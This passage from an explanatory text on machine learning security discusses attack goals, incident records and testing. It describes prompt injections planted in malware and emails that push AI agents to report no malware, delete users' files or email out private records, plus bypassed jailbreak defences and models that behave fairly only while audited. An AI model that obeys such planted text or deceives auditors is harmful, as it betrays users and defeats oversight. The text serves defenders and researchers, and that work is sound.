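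The argument depends on the words "always" and "exactly", so it no longer applies if the lender accepts a gap of 2 points or an occasional failure. Duddu's team mention methods that reconcile the two properties approximately, with some loss of accuracy.

The link between adversarial training and membership inference is an observed trade-off without such a proof, and part of it seems to come from the training method. In Song's experiment, difference-based training gave almost the same robust accuracy as standard adversarial training, but membership inference was 8.6 points less accurate.

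Some apparent effects of a defence on other goals come entirely from how researchers tested the model. Models trained with DP-SGD, a privacy defence, sometimes seemed robust to evasion because attackers could not use their gradients, but attacks that did not need gradients still worked. Other researchers found that such models can be robust with the right training settings, so privacy does not consistently help or harm robustness.

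### Pareto comparisons

Vassilev and colleagues' NIST taxonomy recommends a Pareto comparison for choosing between defences that involve trade-offs. One model is a Pareto improvement on another if it is at least as good on every property and better on at least one. An owner can discard any model for which a Pareto improvement exists, without deciding how much privacy to give up for a point of accuracy.

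The comparison often does not identify a single best model. In the table from Song's experiment, the ordinary model has the best accuracy and privacy but no robustness, while the standard adversarial model has the best robustness and the worst privacy. Distributional training is more accurate than difference-based training but less robust. The comparison rules out none of the four models, because none is a Pareto improvement on any other.

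A negligible loss on one property can keep a model from counting as an improvement over another. Difference-based training beats standard adversarial training on accuracy and privacy, but its robust accuracy is 0.11 percentage points lower, or 11 images out of 10,000. An owner could treat such small differences as ties and discard the standard model. The more properties the owner compares, the more likely each model is to be best at one of them, so the owner can discard fewer models.

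The result also depends on which attacks the tester ran. A better membership inference attack might expose one model much more than another and reverse their privacy ranking. Doing badly on a property that nobody measured, such as the gap between groups, does not lower a model's ranking.

The owner still has to decide which property matters most. The lender might rule out any model that leaks too much or whose fairness gap exceeds a legal limit, then choose the one that stops the most fraud. Cresswell advises owners to set such priorities before development, together with the people who will use the model or be subject to its decisions. An owner who waits for the results can pick priorities that favour the model it already prefers.

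## Which goals real attackers have pursued

An owner setting priorities needs to know which attacks to expect. The number of papers about an attack is a poor guide, because researchers tend to study the systems they can access, and few companies open their security products to researchers.

### Do attackers use gradients?

At a July 2022 seminar on machine learning security, several participants from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence of this in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems. They found no incident that involved gradients or the small, calculated changes to inputs studied in most evasion research.

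They also got data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the company's model was unsure about 9,000 pages, and experts had to check them by hand. The team went through these pages and found that the vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. A small subset of the rest contained simple tricks that phishers have used for decades.

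This sample could easily have missed the best attacks. It contained only pages near the model's decision boundary, but an attacker who can compute gradients could push a page's score far past that boundary. The model would then classify the page as safe with high confidence, and no expert would see it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

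Their finding is also about technique rather than goals. Phishers who use old tricks and phishers who use gradients both want to get a malicious page past the detector. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who repeatedly makes random changes to a file and keeps the best version. A test that checks only whether malicious files get through would count this attacker's successes too.

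According to Apruzzese and colleagues, attackers prefer simple methods because they want to reach their objective with the fewest resources. Researchers usually measure an attacker's effort in queries, which can mislead. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on what they already knew about phishing. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money, and none counted people's time.

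The model is also only one part of the system that attackers have to beat. Facebook's spam detector had four layers, and the top ones blocked large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Spammers got no immediate answer, so they could not easily tell which of their changes had worked.

A more recent paper, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), makes a similar argument about programs that detect intruders on a network. Outsiders can't see the gradients of the programs' models, and the programs aren't built to answer outsiders' queries. However, the paper relies on the work of Apruzzese's team for its claim that real cases are absent.

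### Incidents and exercises in MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, run by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. MITRE (2026) labels each case study as either an incident or an exercise, in which researchers attack a system to show that they can. The 22 cases numbered 0 to 8 and 35 to 47 consist of 15 exercises and seven incidents.

| Incident | Who acted | What they wanted from the AI system | Result |
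|---|---|---|---|
| Altered ransomware samples on VirusTotal, a site for sharing malware | Unknown | Unclear | An unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family |
| Shanghai tax office's face recognition | Two people | To pass as somebody else | $77 million in fraud |
| Clearview AI's source code | Security researchers | Access to its private code | Access to passwords, keys and 70,000 video samples |
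| SesameOp malware | Unknown spies | A hidden channel for sending commands | Spying on a system where they had been for months |
| Skynet malware | Unknown | A verdict of "no malware" | Failed on the models tested |
| LAMEHUG malware | APT28, a Russian state-backed group | Commands for finding and stealing files | Malware that got its commands from a language model |
| Amazon Q coding assistant | A GitHub user | Deletion of users' files | Failed because of a coding error |

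Only the tax fraud clearly shows an outsider making a model give a wrong answer and profiting from it. The people behind SesameOp and LAMEHUG used AI services as tools against somebody else. In the Clearview case, the researchers got in through a badly configured server and did not attack a model.

MITRE also grades the evidence for each technique. Its *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. A "realized" technique need not have succeeded, so Skynet's failed attempt would count.

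### Fraud and sabotage

The tax fraud is a case of targeted evasion. From 2018, two people in China took over the camera input to a face-recognition system so that it accepted them as someone else. This got them into the local government's tax system, where they sent invoices in the name of a fake company. The attack was targeted because it worked only if the system mistook them for the person they were impersonating.

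Researchers have evaded other commercial products in exercises. One team got malicious files past Cylance's malware detector by adding a certain string of text to the end of each file. Another built a copy of Proofpoint's email filter and used what they learned from it to get malicious emails past the real one. The fraudster who copies the lender's model to test his application in private uses the same method.

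Skynet, a malware program that surfaced in June 2025, contained a prompt injection aimed at language models that analyse malware. Its author wrote the injection to make a model forget its instructions and reply that it had detected no malware. Check Point, the security company that found the program, tried the injection on several models without success. The program was also unfinished, since it collected files but never sent them anywhere. Like the spammers of 2004, its author wanted to get past a filter, in this case a language model.

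Some attackers want to cause damage rather than make money. In 2016, Twitter users coordinated to send abusive messages to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, and succeeded in making it abuse other users. Microsoft shut Tay down within 24 hours of its launch, so an attack on the content of its answers also ended the service for everyone.

On 13 July 2025, someone used a badly restricted access token to add code to the extension that provides the Amazon Q assistant in a popular programming tool. The code was meant to start an agent with instructions to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon included it in a public release four days later and identified the problem six days after that. According to Amazon, a syntax error stopped the code from running, and no customers were affected. The attack failed by luck, so its zero success rate doesn't measure how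 well the assistant would have resisted the instructions.

### Data theft through assistants

The evidence for data theft through assistants is weaker, because the cases in this part of ATLAS come from researchers. In 2024 the security company PromptArmor showed that indirect prompt injection could make Slack's AI assistant leak data. In 2025 the company Zenity built a customer-service agent modelled on one by the consulting firm McKinsey. The agent read incoming emails, looked up the customer's history, and forwarded the request to a suitable consultant. Zenity's researchers sent it emails that made it reveal its tools and sources of information. They then wrote another email that made it retrieve private customer records and email them out.

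Success meant that the records reached someone outside the organisation. Microsoft, whose software the agent used, fixed the problem, but MITRE warns that other prompts may still work. These exercises show that thieves could achieve this goal with the tools available, but not that any have. A thief who succeeded might leave little more evidence than an email from the company's own agent.

Thieves may also want an assistant's computing time. A researcher found hundreds of control pages for the personal assistant ClawdBot (now called OpenClaw) exposed on the public internet. Some of the assistants' settings contained keys to Anthropic's models, which anyone who had them could use to run the models at the owner's expense.

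### Reported copying campaigns

Developers have reported model extraction, or copying a model through its outputs, on a much larger scale than research papers have. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its language model, Claude, and train their own models on those exchanges.

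| Company | Exchanges | Abilities it tried to copy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and rewriting politically sensitive answers to satisfy censors |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Using tools, coding, analysing data, operating a computer and understanding images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and using tools as an agent |

Distillation means training a model on another model's answers, and developers routinely do it with their own models. Anthropic objects because the companies allegedly broke its terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China.

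The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so a per-account query limit would have had to be very strict to stop the copying. Resellers supplied the access, and one ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixing the copying with ordinary customers' requests. Anthropic reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

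These are one company's claims about its competitors. Anthropic describes its evidence, such as internet addresses and request details that it says matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but does not publish the underlying records. It also uses the case to argue for US chip export limits, which it already supported. Fortune (2026) reports the claims as allegations. TechInformed reports that none of the three companies had responded publicly by the time of its article.

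Even if the account is accurate, it doesn't show how well the copying worked. For the companies, success would mean a new model that codes or reasons better than it would have without Claude's answers. Anthropic could count the exchanges, but measuring the improvement would require training a second version of the model without those answers.

### Why attacks on fairness and explanations are missing

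None of these incidents was a deliberate attempt to widen a gap between demographic groups or to falsify a model's explanations. This could be because few people want to do either, because nobody measures the effects, or because such cases are recorded elsewhere under other names.

Attackers who want money plausibly lack interest in attacking fairness. The tax fraudsters needed a system to be wrong about particular faces, and changing how it treated whole groups would have earned them nothing. But the people who corrupted Tay had no obvious way to profit, and someone with similar motives might enjoy making a bank's model discriminate. A lack of interest in attacking explanations is much less plausible, because a company that discriminates has good reason to hide it from a regulator.

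Attacks on fairness could also go unnoticed. The security company McAfee discovered the altered samples on VirusTotal because an unusual number of reports named the same ransomware. If someone poisoned the lender's data against group B, the lender would see no similar pattern, because each refused applicant sees only one decision. If a routine test then showed a 12-point gap, the staff would probably suspect a change in applicants or a programming mistake. They might fix the gap by retraining on newer data and never look for false records.

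Attacks on explanations are most likely missing because they are recorded under other names. Lawyers already have terms for fairwashing, such as fraud and false reporting. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a close parallel outside AI. Their software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while a test was running, much like a biased model that gives fair outputs only when an auditor tests it. When the deception came to light in 2015, regulators treated it as a breach of pollution law by the manufacturer, so a list of attacks on car software would probably have left it out.

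How organisations divide the work has a similar effect. Chang and colleagues define AI security as protection against unauthorised use, availability attacks and loss of integrity, and put fairness and transparency under AI safety. In a company that follows this division, a report of bias may never reach the people who look for attackers. ATLAS sorts attackers' aims into 16 tactics, none of which mentions fairness or explanations.

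Regular checks could help show whether known fairness attacks are rare because few attackers attempt them or because few people look for them. If many lenders compared results across groups after each retraining, looked for false records behind every unexplained gap, and found none for years, it would be reasonable to conclude that few people attack fairness.

### How incident records are selected

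An attack enters the public record only if somebody notices it, recognises it as an attack on an AI system, and publishes it. The expected number of records is therefore

number of attacks × P(noticed) × P(recognised, if noticed) × P(published, if recognised).

Suppose there are 1,000 frauds against lending models and 1,000 attempts at membership inference. Victims notice half the frauds because the frauds lose them money, but they notice only 1% of the membership inference attempts because the queries look ordinary. If victims recognise 20% of what they notice as attacks and publish 10% of those, the public record will contain about ten frauds and probably no membership inference attacks.

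Whether an attack is published depends on who benefits. Security researchers gain a reputation by publishing their attacks, which helps explain why ATLAS has so many exercises. Criminals prefer to keep theirs secret. A bank may not want its customers to know that somebody fooled its model, whereas Anthropic had reasons to publicise the copying of Claude.

The people who compile a list also influence what it contains. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project that helped add more than 20 case studies and expanded coverage of agents and language models. The 16 contributing organisations include five banks and several security companies, which are most likely to report the threats they already watch for. Entry dates can also mislead. On one day in November 2025, MITRE added seven exercises, two of which dated from February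 2024, so a chart of new entries would show a sudden increase in November 2025 even though the attacks took place over more than a year.

Attacks can also go unrecorded because companies don't expect them. When researchers asked practitioners whether they secured their machine-learning systems, a typical reply was "Why do so?" Companies that see no threat are unlikely to look for attacks, and the resulting lack of reports then looks like evidence that there is no threat.

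### Rarity and priorities

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that defenders should prioritise likely attacks and weigh the cost of each defence. But a rare attack can still be worth defending against if it would cause large losses and the defence is cheap.

Suppose a successful attack on fairness would cost the lender $20 million in fines and compensation. Comparing the two groups' results after each retraining costs $5,000 a year and would prevent half of that loss. The check pays for itself if the chance of an attack is above 0.05% a year, or once in 2,000 years. The lender can't determine from incident records whether the true chance is above or below this. If 1,000 lenders each faced that risk, about five attacks would occur in ten years. If 1% of attacks reached the public record, probably none of those five would appear in it.

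The past rarity of an attack is also a weak guide to what attackers will do next. Phishers have little reason to compute gradients while old tricks work, but that could change if detectors learned to catch those tricks. Costs also change. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at Sophos, a security company, who considered the expensive part of such an attack to be building a tool that produces many varied attacks that share no obvious mark. Automated attackers such as OpenAI's GPT-Red can now do some of that work.

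Apruzzese's team also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. This is compatible with Carlini and colleagues' case for adaptive attacks. A filter that catches only familiar tricks may prevent most of the lender's fraud losses this year, but that success doesn't show it would still work once fraudsters knew about it.

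## From a stated goal to a defence and a test

Once the lender has decided which attacks to prepare for, it needs a test for each one. The table below describes the attack for each of nine goals. The limits are examples, and another lender might set them differently.

| Goal | Who might want it | The attack succeeds if | Side condition | Likeliest point of entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong approval | A fraudster | The model approves an application it ought to refuse | No false statement that a routine check would expose | Inputs |
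| General inaccuracy | A competitor | Accuracy falls below 80% | No more sham applications than she can file | Training data |
| Higher costs | A vandal | The month's computing bill exceeds the budget | Answers stay correct, so nobody complains | Documents the assistant reads |
| Unequal treatment | A rival who wants group B's business | The equalized odds difference (EOD) exceeds 10 points | Accuracy falls by less than 2 points | Training data |
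| False reasons | A manager at the lender | Refusal letters omit postcode when it was a main reason | Decisions stay the same | Explanation software |
| Membership | An applicant's neighbour | He correctly concludes that her file was in the training data | Too few queries for staff to notice | Queries |
| A copy of the model | Another lender | The copy agrees with the original on 95% of applicants | Too few queries for staff to notice | Queries |
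| A forged payslip | An applicant | The assistant writes one that would convince a landlord | Too few refused requests to get his account banned | Inputs |
| A false summary | An applicant with an invented income | The assistant tells the loan officer that the income is verified | The rest of the summary looks normal | Documents the assistant reads |

For each goal, the next table gives a measure, a defence, and what an attacker could still do after the lender adopts that defence.

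| Goal | Measure | Relevant defence | What the defence leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong approval | Attack success rate on applications the model correctly refused | Adversarial training | Kinds of change that were not in the training |
| General inaccuracy | Accuracy on test data that outsiders cannot reach | Screening new training records | Poison that affects only a few applicants |
| Higher costs | Added tokens per request | A token limit per request | Unfinished answers at the limit |
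| Unequal treatment | EOD on the same protected test data | Comparing groups after each retraining | Gaps that need a trigger or are too small to detect |
| False reasons | Share of letters that omit postcode when changing it would reverse the refusal | An auditor with access to the code and real decisions | Reasons that are true but selective |
| Membership | True-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Differential privacy | Facts about the whole dataset, and files the assistant opens |
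| A copy of the model | Agreement on the applications the copier cares about | Query limits and less detailed answers | Queries spread over many accounts |
| A forged payslip | Quality of the best forgery in a set number of attempts | Refusal training and filters | Requests that look innocent one at a time |
| A false summary | Share of test cases in which the false report appears | Checking incomes against an outside source | Every other statement in the summary |

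A defence against wrong approvals has to cover every way of getting one, not just the most likely. Even if the lender trains its model on altered applications, the fraudster could still plant a backdoor in the training data, or hide text in his bank statement that makes the assistant describe him favourably. A tester who only altered applications would measure only evasion, and the lender might mistake the result for its total exposure to fraud.

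Chang and colleagues similarly recommend starting from the attacker's objective. One of their 19 objectives is "communication compromise", which means intercepting, altering or faking messages between an AI system and its users. A company worried about this would test every technique listed under that objective and adapt the tests to its priorities, its industry, the rules it must follow and its system's design. However, the framework lists each technique under only one objective, and they note that a technique often serves several. A tester who tried only the techniques under one objective could therefore miss others that lead to the same result.

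### Why the scores have no common scale

Suppose the lender runs its tests and finds an accuracy of 86%, an EOD of 20 points, a true-positive rate of 5% for membership inference, and one reply in 10,000 that reveals a password from the system prompt. The lender can't tell from these numbers alone which problem is worst.

Accuracy is a mean. With 1,000 test applicants, ten new errors lower it by one point, whoever they affect.

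A gap between groups can shrink because one group gets worse results. If the error rate is 10% among 800 cases in group A and 30% in group B, raising group A's rate to 30% closes the gap but adds 160 errors.

The 5% for membership inference is more serious than it looks next to the 86%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it means an attacker can pick out 50 of every 1,000 people in the training data while wrongly naming only one of every 1,000 people outside it.

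Only the worst case matters for the password, because the attacker needs it only once. Revealing it in one of 10,000 replies is about as bad as revealing it in 5,000 of them.

*Physical AI*, an October 2026 survey, warns against comparing success rates across objectives, and two attacks it describes show why. Both target models that turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. In one, a small patch in the camera's view reduced the robot's success at its tasks by up to 100%. In the other, a backdoor made robots carry out a long series of actions chosen by the attacker, and it worked 58.4% of the time on average. The first figure is the largest effect on any task and the second is an average, so they would be hard to compare even if the attacks had the same goal. The harm could also differ, since a robot that fails at its task may only freeze, while one that follows the attacker's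 plan could do something much worse.

Rates can differ by goal even with the same attack method and target. *SIR* (2026), which automates attacks on agents that operate a computer, breaks down its results on 50 test cases by the attacker's goal. The table shows three of the seven categories.

| Attacker's goal | Claude 4.6 | Claude 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting a service | 100% | 75% | 75% |
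| Changing permissions | 50% | 0% | 17% |
| Stealing data | 20% | 10% | 10% |

The figures for service disruption come from only four cases, so one different outcome would change a figure by 25 percentage points. If the figures held up in a larger test, an agent's overall score would depend heavily on the mix of cases. An agent with rates of 75% for disruption and 10% for theft would have an overall rate of 42.5% on a test with equal numbers of each, but 16.5% on a test with nine thefts for every disruption.

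The lender can compare goals by estimating the expected loss from each. Suppose it expects 1,000 fraudulent applications a year, of which 5% succeed at a cost of $10,000 each. The expected loss is $500,000. It also expects 100 attempts a year to hijack the assistant, each with a 0.2% chance of success, and the first success would leak every applicant's file at a cost of $20 million. The chance of at least one success is about 18%, so the expected loss is $3.6 million, about seven times the loss from fraud, even though each hijacking attempt is far less likely to succeed. These estimates are weakest on the number of attempts, because incident records are a poor guide to it, and on harm to applicants, which may never appear in the lender's accounts.

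### The number of attempts

An attack with a 1% success rate has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries, so how much the lender should worry about that rate depends on how often the attacker can try.

The number of attempts an attacker gets differs from goal to goal. An applicant who wants a forged payslip could send the assistant 100 requests in an afternoon. Someone who poisons the training data gets one try each time the lender retrains its model. If the lender retrains once a year, an attacker with a 1% chance of success per try would need 69 years to reach an even chance of succeeding.

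Repeated tries also help only if the attacker can recognise a success. The applicant can look at each payslip and keep the best. But someone who has extracted 100 different versions of the system prompt, one of them correct, may have no way to tell which one. A tester who compared all 100 with the real prompt would record a success that the attacker could not use.

Reports of a success rate should therefore include the number of tries allowed. *Physical AI* makes this point about robots doing ordinary tasks, where 90% success with retries differs from 90% on the first attempt. With three independent tries, a robot needs only about a 54% success rate on each to reach 90% overall.

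Small success rates take many tests to rule out. To show at the usual 5% significance level that an attack works less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 independent tries without a success. An attacker who can make 1,000 tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once even if the success rate is only 0.1%, and ruling out that rate takes about 3,000 tries without a success.

### Adaptive evaluation

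A fixed test runs the same attacks against every defence. This makes defences easy to compare, but a defence can pass by stopping those attacks and few others.

For example, suppose the lender's model uses the earlier score, 2 × income − 3 × debt, but the lender now rounds both features to the nearest tenth before calculating it. Tiny changes to an application disappear in the rounding, so the gradient is zero. An attack that follows the gradient has no direction to move in, so it fails and the model looks secure. But an applicant who knows about the rounding can use the unrounded score to work out which way to move each feature. Changing his income from 0.5 to 0.6 and his debt from 0.4 to 0.3 still gets him approved, so the rounding does almost nothing to prevent the fraud.

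Many published defences have failed against attacks designed for them. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner defeated ten methods for detecting altered images, in some cases by searching for images that fooled the detector and the classifier at once. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on gradients that misled the attacker, as in the rounding example, and the team broke six of these completely and one partly. Researchers then began to design adaptive attacks on their own defences, but these attacks were often weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past all 13 defences they studied, whose developers had tried to test them adaptively. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues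 bypassed 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero.

An adaptive tester keeps the attacker's goal fixed and changes the method to suit the defence. A natural place to start is with attacks the defence doesn't cover. If the lender limits the tokens per request, the tester can plant puzzles that keep token use just below the limit. If the lender compares groups after each retraining, the tester can try to create poison that harms group B only when a trigger is present.

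The tester can also attack whatever the defence relies on. *Physical AI* describes RoboGuard, which checks a robot's plans against safety rules before the robot acts. Its developers tested it against fixed and adaptive jailbreaks and on harmless tasks. But RoboGuard needs a correct description of the scene, so an attacker who can corrupt that description may get a dangerous plan approved.

A defence may also work perfectly and still not hinder an attacker with a different goal. In another example from *Physical AI*, a safety filter limits a robot's force and speed, but the robot can obey both limits and still carry a cup to a place the attacker chose.

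Adaptive tests have a drawback too, because scores are harder to compare when each defence has faced a different attack. The lender could use a fixed test to discard the weakest defences, then focus adaptive attacks on the one it means to use.

### Success as a violated objective

So far, the success condition has been the attacker's, but *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) starts from the defender's side. In a penetration test, a company pays testers to attack its systems, and they traditionally show success by taking control of something, such as an administrator's account or a database. An attacker who hides instructions in a document may never take control of anything in this sense.

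Allahbakhsh and colleagues propose that an AI system has been penetrated if, under a stated threat model, an attacker can feasibly make it violate one of its operational objectives. An operational objective is an outcome or limit that the system is supposed to maintain even under attack. It has to be specific, such as "the assistant never reports an income as verified unless an outside source confirms it" rather than "the assistant should be trustworthy".

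Their test has six steps:

1. Define the operational objectives.
2. Identify the model-driven behaviour that affects each one, including what other software and people do with the model's output.
3. List the ways in which an attacker could influence that behaviour.
4. Decide what would count as a violation.
5. Run realistic attacks, repeatedly if the system's behaviour varies.
6. Report the whole chain, from what the attacker did to the objective that failed.

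They illustrate the method with an invented assistant that helps a security team sort through alerts. The attacker has no access to the team's systems but can plant text in places the assistant will read, such as a web page or a file name. The testers first run an alert without the planted text to check that the assistant rates it as serious, then run it again with the text. The attack succeeds if, for example, the assistant recommends closing the alert or leaves out important evidence, but not if its summary just contains a clumsy sentence.

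The test can also end without a confirmed penetration. If the attack works only with certain settings or permissions, the result is conditional. If the attacker changes the system's behaviour but violates no defined objective, the testers record a "behavioral susceptibility". An error that no attacker could feasibly cause is an ordinary quality problem. The lender could use these grades to distinguish attack findings from ordinary errors, because its model makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions without any attacker.

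The proposal works well for the false summary, because the lender has an obvious objective and the testers can see in the output that the planted text violates it. It works less well for attack goals that violate no stated objective. For example, the lender's only written objective might be 90% accuracy, and poisoned data might move errors from group A to group B without changing the total. The testers would probably not compare the groups, since no objective requires it. Even if they did, they could report at most a susceptibility, for which Allahbakhsh and colleagues suggest monitoring, more tests or less authority for the model.

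Allahbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that objectives are hard to specify, partly because they involve value judgements. A list of attack goals can help. For each goal in the lender's table, its staff could ask which objective a successful attack would violate, and write one if none exists. This does not work for false reasons, because the attacker may be the manager who writes the objectives. An auditor or regulator would have to supply that objective.

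Privacy attacks are harder to fit to the definition. The neighbour who tests for membership sends ordinary queries and gets the same answers anybody would, so comparing the model's behaviour with and without an attacker would show no difference. Allahbakhsh and colleagues list "privacy-violating disclosure" as a possible failure, and their definition of a violation includes behaviour that only enables an objective to fail. So if the lender's objective is that outsiders cannot tell whose files were in the training data, the model's normal answers can count as the violation. The testers would still have to measure how accurate the attacker's guesses are, because no single answer is wrong.

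Even this reading fails if the lender publishes its model. The neighbour can then download the parameters and run the attack on his own computer. The lender's system does nothing during the attack, so its behaviour can't violate an objective. The neighbour hasn't penetrated the system in the traditional sense either. A definition of success that covers this attack has to include what the attacker learns as well as what the system does.

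### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Some objectives come from the law. The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. One example on the European Commission's *AI Act* page is credit scoring that can deny people a loan. If the lender operates in the EU, the Act likely covers its loan model.

Article 15 of the Act deals with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, the protective measures must address:

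- data poisoning
- model poisoning, meaning manipulation of ready-made components used in training
- adversarial examples or model evasion
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

The article lists poisoning and evasion by technique, and confidentiality attacks by goal. It does not list slowdowns, unequal treatment, false explanations, misuse or hijacking. However, the measures only have to "include" those listed, so the list is not exhaustive, and the general duty could cover several of the missing goals. For example, hidden text that changes a summary alters the system's output, and a planted puzzle may alter its performance. An attacker who poisons the data to harm group B uses a listed technique, but the article doesn't require the lender to compare groups.

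The general duty covers other attack goals poorly. A manager who falsifies the lender's explanations is not an unauthorised third party, and an applicant who asks the assistant for a forged payslip may be an authorised user. Membership inference does not alter the system, so the wording of the general duty does not cover it, even though the list includes confidentiality attacks.

Article 15 mentions bias only for systems that keep learning after release. Their developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs affect later inputs. This could limit the damage if the lender retrained its model on its own unfair decisions, but the rule applies whether or not anyone has attacked the system.

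Other articles of the Act, as adopted in 2024, partly fill this gap. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against them. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions, including those about credit, a right to a clear and meaningful explanation. These duties concern the condition of the data and the explanation, regardless of who is responsible for it, so they can apply where the lender itself is the attacker, but they do not specify how an auditor can detect deliberate deception.

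For misuse, the closest provision is Article 55, which requires adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models. That duty falls on the company that developed the model behind the lender's assistant, not the lender. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55.

The requirements for credit scoring were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension, because the new date is fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready. A system already on the market by that date falls under the requirements only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the lender keeps using its current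 model, Article 15 might never apply to it unless yearly retraining counts as a significant change.

The amendment also makes one of the lender's tests easier. To compare groups defined by ethnicity or health, the lender needs sensitive personal data. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Act previously allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process such data to detect and correct bias. The permission now covers providers and users of AI systems in general, if the processing is strictly necessary. A lender that bought its model from a supplier can therefore use this permission too, but must still comply with data protection law.
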